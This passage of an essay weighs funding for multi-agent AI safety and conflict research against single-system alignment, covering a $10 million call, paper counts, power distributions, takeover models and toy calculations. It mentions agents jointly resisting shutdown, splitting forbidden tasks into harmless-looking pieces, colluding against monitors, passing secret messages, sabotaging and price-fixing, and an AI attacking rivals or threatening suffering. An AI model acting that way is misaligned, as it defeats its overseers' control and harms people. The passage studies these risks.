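
- Sandboxes and testbeds: the funders regard the lack of realistic ones as the main bottleneck. They also want to know when a small, cheap model can stand in for an advanced one, and when results from a simulation should count as evidence about the real world.
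- The science of agent networks: researchers might test whether agents resist shutdown together, or split a forbidden task into pieces that each look harmless.
- Agent infrastructure: the funders prefer tests and improvements of existing systems for identity, reputation and commitment, because they doubt that a newcomer could displace systems that many agents already use.
- Oversight and control: ways to detect secret messages between agents, to trace a failure back to the agents that caused it, and to slow a network down when it becomes unstable.

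The funders based the call on three of their own documents. Google DeepMind's is *Distributional AGI Safety*, the Foundation's is the report by Hammond and colleagues, and ARIA's is the thesis behind its Scaling Trust programme, that AI agents need a way to make secure contracts without a middleman. The call therefore shows that these organisations are willing to fund their own ideas, not that a new set of experts has independently concluded that the field is neglected.

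Applications closed on 8 August, and the funders expect to announce the awards in autumn 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Blog* lists no awards from the call among its announcements up to 9 September. Until the funders choose projects, the $10 million is only the maximum they might award. Even after they choose, Schmidt Sciences normally pays for long projects one year at a time and doesn't guarantee the later years.

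### What AI companies publish

AI companies have far more money than these charities, so their choices could matter more. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, placing each in the category that fits it best. Improving human feedback had the most papers, with 31, followed by interpretability with 19, while multi-agent safety had none.

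Delaney and colleagues warn that the count of zero understates the companies' work. They searched company websites, and also looked for papers whose first author worked at one of the companies and whose title contained certain safety terms. That search missed Melting Pot, DeepMind's set of tests of how agents behave in groups. The count would also exclude a paper that was partly about interaction between agents if it fit another category better, and it doesn't include work the companies haven't published.

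DeepMind also had a team called "Game Theory and Multi-Agent". The team didn't describe its work as safety research, but Delaney and colleagues thought some of it was probably relevant. They also note that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind sat on the Foundation's board, which suggests that senior people were more interested than the number of papers implies.

Finding no papers from three companies is also weak evidence about how much research others have done. Delaney and colleagues found no papers from the companies on controlling untrusted AI systems either, although researchers elsewhere had already published on it.

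The count of zero is now out of date. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Distributional AGI Safety* in December 2025, and Anthropic published its experiments on sabotage, price-fixing and group decisions in 2026. An updated count might still be a small share of the total, since research on other kinds of safety has continued too.

Delaney and colleagues also listed multi-agent safety among three areas that companies would probably not have much more reason to pursue in future, partly because it can be hard to tell whose system caused a failure. The attack on Hugging Face is a counterexample, because investigators traced it to agents run by one company, which then had a strong reason to fix the problem. The prediction may be more accurate for failures between agents from several companies.

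### Why the totals are hard to compare

Calling a field neglected requires a comparison. ARIA has committed £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI, according to Delaney and colleagues. The programme supports attempts to prove mathematically that an AI system stays below a certain level of risk. ARIA's commitment to this one approach is nearly six times the total of about £10.3 million that two charities, CLR and the Cooperative AI Foundation, spent on all their work from 2022 to 2024.

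The comparison also shows the weakness of counting company papers. Only two of the 80 papers were about making systems safe by design, the category that includes mathematical proofs, yet a government agency made the subject one of the better-funded parts of AI safety.

The £59 million is a commitment, while the £10.3 million is what the charities actually spent. Commitments and plans can differ greatly from final spending. For 2024, Clifton appealed for $770,000 to help the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) reach its target budget. *CLR Budget 2024* gave a middle spending estimate of £2.17 million and a full budget of £2.87 million. CLR spent £2.36 million.

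Adding up the figures for different organisations can also count the same money twice. For example, the Cooperative AI Foundation gave CLR a grant that helped pay for CLR's work on spite, so that money appears in both organisations' spending. If the Foundation contributes to the $10 million call, that contribution could be counted twice too.

Labels cause larger errors, in both directions. A paper on how one model can reliably monitor another might appear under "oversight", although collusion between the two models is one of the main risks of such monitoring. An economist who studies pricing algorithms may never mention AI safety. On the other hand, the Foundation's total includes research on how AI can help people cooperate, which does little to prevent conflict between AI systems.

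Research that makes agents better at working in teams is the hardest to classify. Companies have commercial reasons to do a lot of it. Teaching a thousand copies of a model to divide up a programming job could count as progress on miscoordination, but the same training might make the copies better at colluding, as the attack on Hugging Face suggests. Including all such research would make multi-agent AI look well funded, while excluding all of it would leave out some of the few people with direct experience of how large groups of agents fail.

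A reasonable test is whether the researchers would still do the project if it didn't make the agents more useful. The funders of the $10 million call apply a similar test by asking why companies won't solve the problem. The first test works less well for past spending, because neither charity lists the purpose of each project in its accounts.

### How much reaches bargaining and conflict

Most of the new money seems likely to go to infrastructure, monitoring and tests. Of the 13 numbered research directions in the last three areas of the call, only two deal directly with making and keeping deals, and both are part of agent infrastructure. One includes ways to settle disputes and renegotiate agreements that break down, and the other concerns commitments. If the funders divided $10 million equally among the four areas and gave half the infrastructure money to these two directions, the two would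 receive a total of $1.25 million over up to two years. The real division will depend on which proposals the funders receive and choose.

The rest of the call has some relevance to conflict. A working system for commitments would help with the unreliable promises that Fearon and Powell blame for many wars. The funders ask for commitments that bind each party only if the others are bound too, and for defences against threats. Researchers could use the new testbeds to study negotiations between agents from rival companies. But secure contracts don't settle disagreements about fairness or remove spite, and testbeds built around virtual marketplaces may reveal little about disputes in which one side can threaten to destroy the other.

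Some research on these harder problems happens outside CLR. In July 2026, for example, the Cooperative AI Foundation published "Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives". But the amount of money is small. CLR's entire 2025 budget was £1.5 million, and a substantial part of its effort went to work on personas rather than bargaining and conflict.

Multi-agent safety in general is now hard to call neglected, because a leading AI company, a government agency and several philanthropic organisations are paying for it. Work on catastrophic bargaining between AI systems still seems neglected, but its small budget doesn't prove that it should get more money. Donors may have overlooked a good opportunity, or they may have considered it and decided that the theory was too speculative to be worth more. CLR knows the subject better than most donors do, and its hiring plans for 2026 suggest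 that even its own staff saw more immediate use for extra money in experiments on single models.

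## How the priority depends on the number of powerful AIs, the speed of progress and one's values

Donors who agree about all the existing findings can still disagree about whether to fund more research. A donor has less reason to fund research on conflict between AI systems if they expect one system to end up with no serious rival to fight. They have more reason if they expect a dozen rivals, or if they think a war full of deliberate cruelty would be much worse than extinction. The speed of progress also matters, partly because it affects how many rivals there will be.

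### One winner or several rivals

In a unipolar world, one actor holds nearly all the power. As Clifton noted, this makes conflict less likely only once that actor has become dominant. The period before then could be especially dangerous. In the oil field dispute described earlier, A attacked because B was about to become stronger. If B were about to become too strong for anyone ever to resist, A would have even more reason to attack or to threaten something terrible.

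Conflict research can matter even if the world ends up unipolar, because rivals may be able to do each other catastrophic harm before then. Suppose there is a 30% chance of lasting rivalry and a 70% chance of a unipolar outcome, and that half of the unipolar outcomes follow a period with such rivals. The chance that such rivals exist at some point is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 65%.

Some multi-agent problems don't require rival powers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were all part of one company's tests, and a dominant developer would still run huge numbers of agents that might collude or fail together. But once dominant, it would have much less use for research on bargaining between hostile powers.

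Political scientists have disagreed since the 1960s about which distributions of power are safest, and Clifton takes this as a sign that the question has no simple answer. Two rivals form only one pair that could fight, while five form ten. If each pair had an independent 0.5% chance of a catastrophic war, going from two rivals to five would raise the total risk from 0.5% to about 4.9%. But with five rivals, the others can mediate or join forces against an aggressor, which may lower the risk for each pair.

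Clifton asks how likely each distribution of power is, and which one carries the least risk of catastrophic failures of cooperation. He also asks which policies could concentrate or spread AI abilities without severe side effects, such as an arms race.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that several superintelligent systems would be safer for humanity than one. They imagine that each new AGI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, the winner has a 10% chance of being friendly. If a hundred survive, about ten should be friendly, and people might keep some influence by joining a coalition with them, as small countries do.

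This reasoning works only if the systems' values are fairly independent. If all the developers use similar training methods, one shared flaw could make all hundred systems unfriendly. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also accept that long wars between AI systems could kill bystanders. If such wars were common enough, they say, humanity might do better to gamble once on a single system. Successful conflict research would weaken the case for that gamble.

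### How large a lead would be enough

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also model how one system could come to dominate. They assume that the first AGI wants to disempower all potential rivals as soon as it can. It wins if it can prepare an attack in less time than the next system's lag behind it plus the time that system needs to prepare a defence.

If the lag averages 60 days, the attack 6 and the defence 3, the leader attacks long before its rival is ready. Even if these times vary by a few days, the chance of a single winner in the model is almost 1. If the lag averages 15 days, the attack 30 and the defence 3, the rival is usually ready about 12 days before the attack, and the chance of a single winner falls to about 0.003.

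Attackers may have an advantage when neither side invests much, at least in cyberattacks. An attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defender has missed. If each side has time to find one flaw, they will probably find different ones, and the attack will succeed. A defender with enough resources to find and fix nearly all the flaws is in a much better position.

The model is very simple. It leaves out that governments with nuclear weapons already have some defence, and that a leader that serves its overseer faithfully might not want to attack anyone. In the model, a single winner emerges through an attack, so a unipolar outcome isn't necessarily peaceful.

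### How close the leading developers are

No released model has recently stayed ahead for long. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led on an index of many tests for roughly a year after March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

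The gap between countries is longer. Every model that has led the index since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14.

Whether this gap is shrinking depends on the measure and the date. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes the gap between the top American and Chinese models as almost completely closed. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reports an estimate from early October that the best Chinese models were 3% behind on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 15% earlier in the year.

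By late November the gap looked wider on another index. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports scores of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. A recent change to the index's tests had slightly hurt Chinese models, but the article also describes tighter limits on renting advanced chips and on distillation (training one model on another's output), and suggests that the lag could grow to nine months.

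Public releases may also understate the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the lead because American companies often keep their best models private for longer. It estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work.

A count of leading companies understates how many actors could have powerful AI. According to Epoch AI, the best downloadable models have lagged the best closed models by an average of only four months since January 2026. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones. But many of those companies need the same scarce chips, so a shortage could hold them all back at once.

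The evidence makes it hard to believe that one developer has already escaped all competition, but we can infer less from it about who will hold power later. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, a seven-week lead would be plenty if a decisive attack took six days, but far too short if the attack took a year and the defence a month. We can't tell from test scores which case is more realistic.

### What the speed of progress changes

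Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. In a fast or "hard" takeoff, an AI system could soon gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take over the world. *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016) explains that this would make it much more important to get the system's values right on the first try. This favours research on aligning single systems, since people might be unable to correct a mistake and the system might have no rival to bargain with.

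Slow progress gives others more time to catch up, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one party might still take over. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he later withdrew his support for the original post because a key argument had an important flaw, and offered an improved version.

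The question remains difficult under his definition of a soft takeoff, which is roughly like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. A seven-month lead would then equal about 6 to 58 years of progress at the Industrial Revolution's pace. That could be decisive, unless rivals also learned to copy the leader 10 to 100 times faster.

RAND, an American research organisation, describes a similar disagreement about economic power. One view is that rivals invest and imitate until an early lead disappears, as they have with other technologies. The other is that AGI could let the leader entrench its position permanently. The lead in AI has changed often so far, which fits the first view, but those changes happened before AI systems could do most AI research.

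Takeoff speed cancels out of the LAD model (for lag, attack and defence) because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that both systems need the same time to become able to attack or defend. Speed can still matter indirectly. If a fast takeoff produces systems that are already very advanced when they begin to act, they will need less time to attack and defend, and the leader will be more likely to win unless the lag shrinks too.

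The speed of AI progress also affects how useful today's research will be. If progress is slow, developers can learn from minor accidents and ask aligned AI assistants to help with bargaining theory. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) warns that developers might instead jump to very capable systems without first having weaker ones to help them. People would then have to solve the problem mostly without AI help, and the new systems might face intense competition with little time to work out how to cooperate.

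The speed of AI progress doesn't by itself settle how much conflict research to fund. A fast takeoff makes rival AI systems less likely, but if there are any, early preparation is more valuable. A slow takeoff makes rivals more likely but gives people more opportunities to learn before the stakes become extreme.

The number of rivals can also affect the speed of progress. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who thinks American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian rivals. If they lead by seven months, a longer delay would let those rivals pull ahead. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, and none seemed to have a clear answer.

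The lead may shrink less during a slowdown than Amodei's rule suggests. Suppose learning from American models saves Chinese developers about six months. If American companies held each new model back for six extra months, Chinese developers would also have to wait about six more months to learn from it. ChinaTalk concludes that the balance might change little. If American companies instead limited their own computing power or research, ChinaTalk expects them to lose some of their lead, though probably not all of it.

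### What counts as the worst outcome

Someone who mainly wants to prevent extinction will probably put single-system alignment first, unless rivalry looks like the main reason alignment will fail. A misaligned AI system could kill everyone even without a serious rival. A war between AI systems might also kill everyone, or weaken civilisation so badly that something else later causes extinction, but a war that people survive and recover from matters much less to someone with this priority.

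A war that humanity survives matters relatively more to someone who cares most about people alive now. For them, a war that killed 800 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people would be about a tenth as bad as one that killed everyone. It would be far less than a tenth as bad for someone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent, since most of those generations could still exist after the war.

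Someone who cares mostly about people alive now also has reason to favour work that helps soon. Price-fixing by sales agents, or an accident in a network of agents that runs a hospital, could harm people within a few years. A commitment race between superintelligent systems a century from now would matter much less to this person. They might also accept more risk to get new medicines sooner, because after a long delay the medicines would come too late for many patients.

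For someone who prioritizes preventing extreme suffering, threats and spite matter more than almost any other kind of failure. A misaligned system that wants as many factories as possible might kill people for their land, but it gains nothing by making them suffer. But if it has a rival that cares about people, it can gain by threatening to make them suffer, because a threat is most effective when it targets what the other side most wants to protect. If the rival refuses to give in, the system may carry out the threat to keep its future threats credible.

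A spiteful agent, one that values another's suffering, has a reason to cause that suffering even without a dispute over resources, and may not be satisfied by a good deal on them. It would keep looking for more effective ways to cause harm, whereas an indifferent agent would cause suffering only as a side effect.

CLR mentions two other evolutionary explanations for human spite. Harming distant relatives can improve one's success compared with others, and groups whose members harm outsiders may outcompete other groups.

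Even if training put similar pressures on AI systems, CLR leaves open how a system would come to want to cause vast suffering. An agent that spitefully deletes a competitor's files is a nuisance, but far from an s-risk. The priority of this work therefore also depends on whether AI systems would go beyond ordinary spite and have both the desire and the power to cause suffering on an enormous scale.

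People with different values may also prefer different distributions of power. Ten friendly systems among a hundred might reassure someone who fears extinction, because they could protect humanity. Someone who fears extreme suffering might prefer that a single indifferent system hold all the power, because hostile systems in the mixed group would have someone to threaten. These two people could therefore disagree about whether policies that help more developers catch up reduce or increase the danger.

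### A toy calculation

The numbers below only illustrate how these factors combine. They compare how much the same amount of extra work in each of two fields would reduce the probability of a catastrophe.

Suppose there is a 0.6 chance of a multipolar world and a 0.02 chance of catastrophic conflict in such a world, and that one unit of conflict research averts 1% of that risk. That unit then reduces the chance of catastrophic conflict by 0.6 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.00012, or 12 in 100,000.

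Suppose the risk of catastrophe from a single misaligned system is 0.10 and one unit of single-system alignment work averts 0.2% of that risk. That unit reduces the risk by 0.10 × 0.002 = 0.0002, or 20 in 100,000. Conflict work is therefore 0.6 times as valuable as single-system work if both catastrophes are equally bad. The other rows change the assumptions about conflict and treat every single-system catastrophe as extinction.

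| Assumption about conflict | Value of conflict work | Value of single-system work | Conflict work relative to single-system work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 0.00012 | 0.0002 | 0.6 |
| Losses from conflict count ten times as much | 0.0012 | 0.0002 | 6 |
| The chance of multipolarity is 0.1 | 0.00002 | 0.0002 | 0.1 |
| Both of these changes | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 1 |
| Half of conflicts cause extinction, and only extinction counts | 0.00006 | 0.0002 | 0.3 |
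| Half cause extinction, half kill a fifth of people, and only people alive now count | 0.000072 | 0.0002 | 0.36 |

The tenfold weight represents the view that the suffering in such a conflict would make it ten times as bad as extinction. With that weight, conflict work is six times as valuable as single-system work. If the chance of multipolarity is only 0.1 and no extra weight is applied, conflict work is a tenth as valuable as single-system work.

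In this example, the two fields would only be equal even if a multipolar world were certain, so the number of rivals alone can't put conflict work ahead. At the original probability of 0.6, giving losses from conflict a weight of about 1.7 would also make them equal.

A faster or slower takeoff could change several of these estimates at once. If a fast takeoff halved the chance of multipolarity to 0.3 but doubled the risk of conflict between any rivals to 0.04, the value of conflict work would stay at 0.00012. That value would rise if the lack of helpful AI assistants also made early research more useful.

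### Which numbers have evidence behind them

The chance of multipolarity has the most direct evidence. There are many AI developers and the leaders are only slightly ahead, which supports a fairly high probability, but not 0.6 specifically. This evidence could change quickly if one developer automated its research before the others.

The two risks are much more speculative. Experiments have shown that agents can sabotage one another or break agreements, but not how often powerful systems would start a catastrophic war. Informed people have reached very different conclusions, as Critch and Shulman did in the 2021 debate.

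The estimates of the fraction of each risk that research would avert are the weakest inputs. Nobody has yet seen either kind of research prevent a catastrophe, and conflict research could do harm. A project equally likely to reduce or increase the conflict risk by 1% would have an expected value of zero.

When an estimate is this uncertain, a single best guess can be misleading. Suppose the chance of catastrophic conflict in a multipolar world is equally likely to be 0.002 or 0.2. The average is 0.101, about five times the 0.02 in the example, and conflict work would then be worth about 0.0006, three times as much as single-system work. Best guesses for the other inputs can be misleading in the same way, so a donor should consider the range of plausible values as well as the most likely one.

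The calculation also treats the two risks as separate, although each can affect the other. Better alignment could prevent some conflicts because a faithful system would consult its overseer. If one unit of alignment work also averted 0.2% of the conflict risk, its value would rise only from 0.0002 to 0.000224. An agreement between rivals might also give developers more time to align their systems. If one unit of conflict work also averted 0.1% of the single-system risk, its value would rise from 0.00012 to 0.00022, making the two fields almost equally valuable per unit of work.

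Neither half of the calculation includes collusion, correlated failures or other problems within one company's group of agents. The model also leaves out how much work people have already done. The first few researchers in a field can usually choose easier problems than the hundredth, so extra work on catastrophic bargaining could be more valuable because little is now spent on it, if researchers can make progress on it at all.
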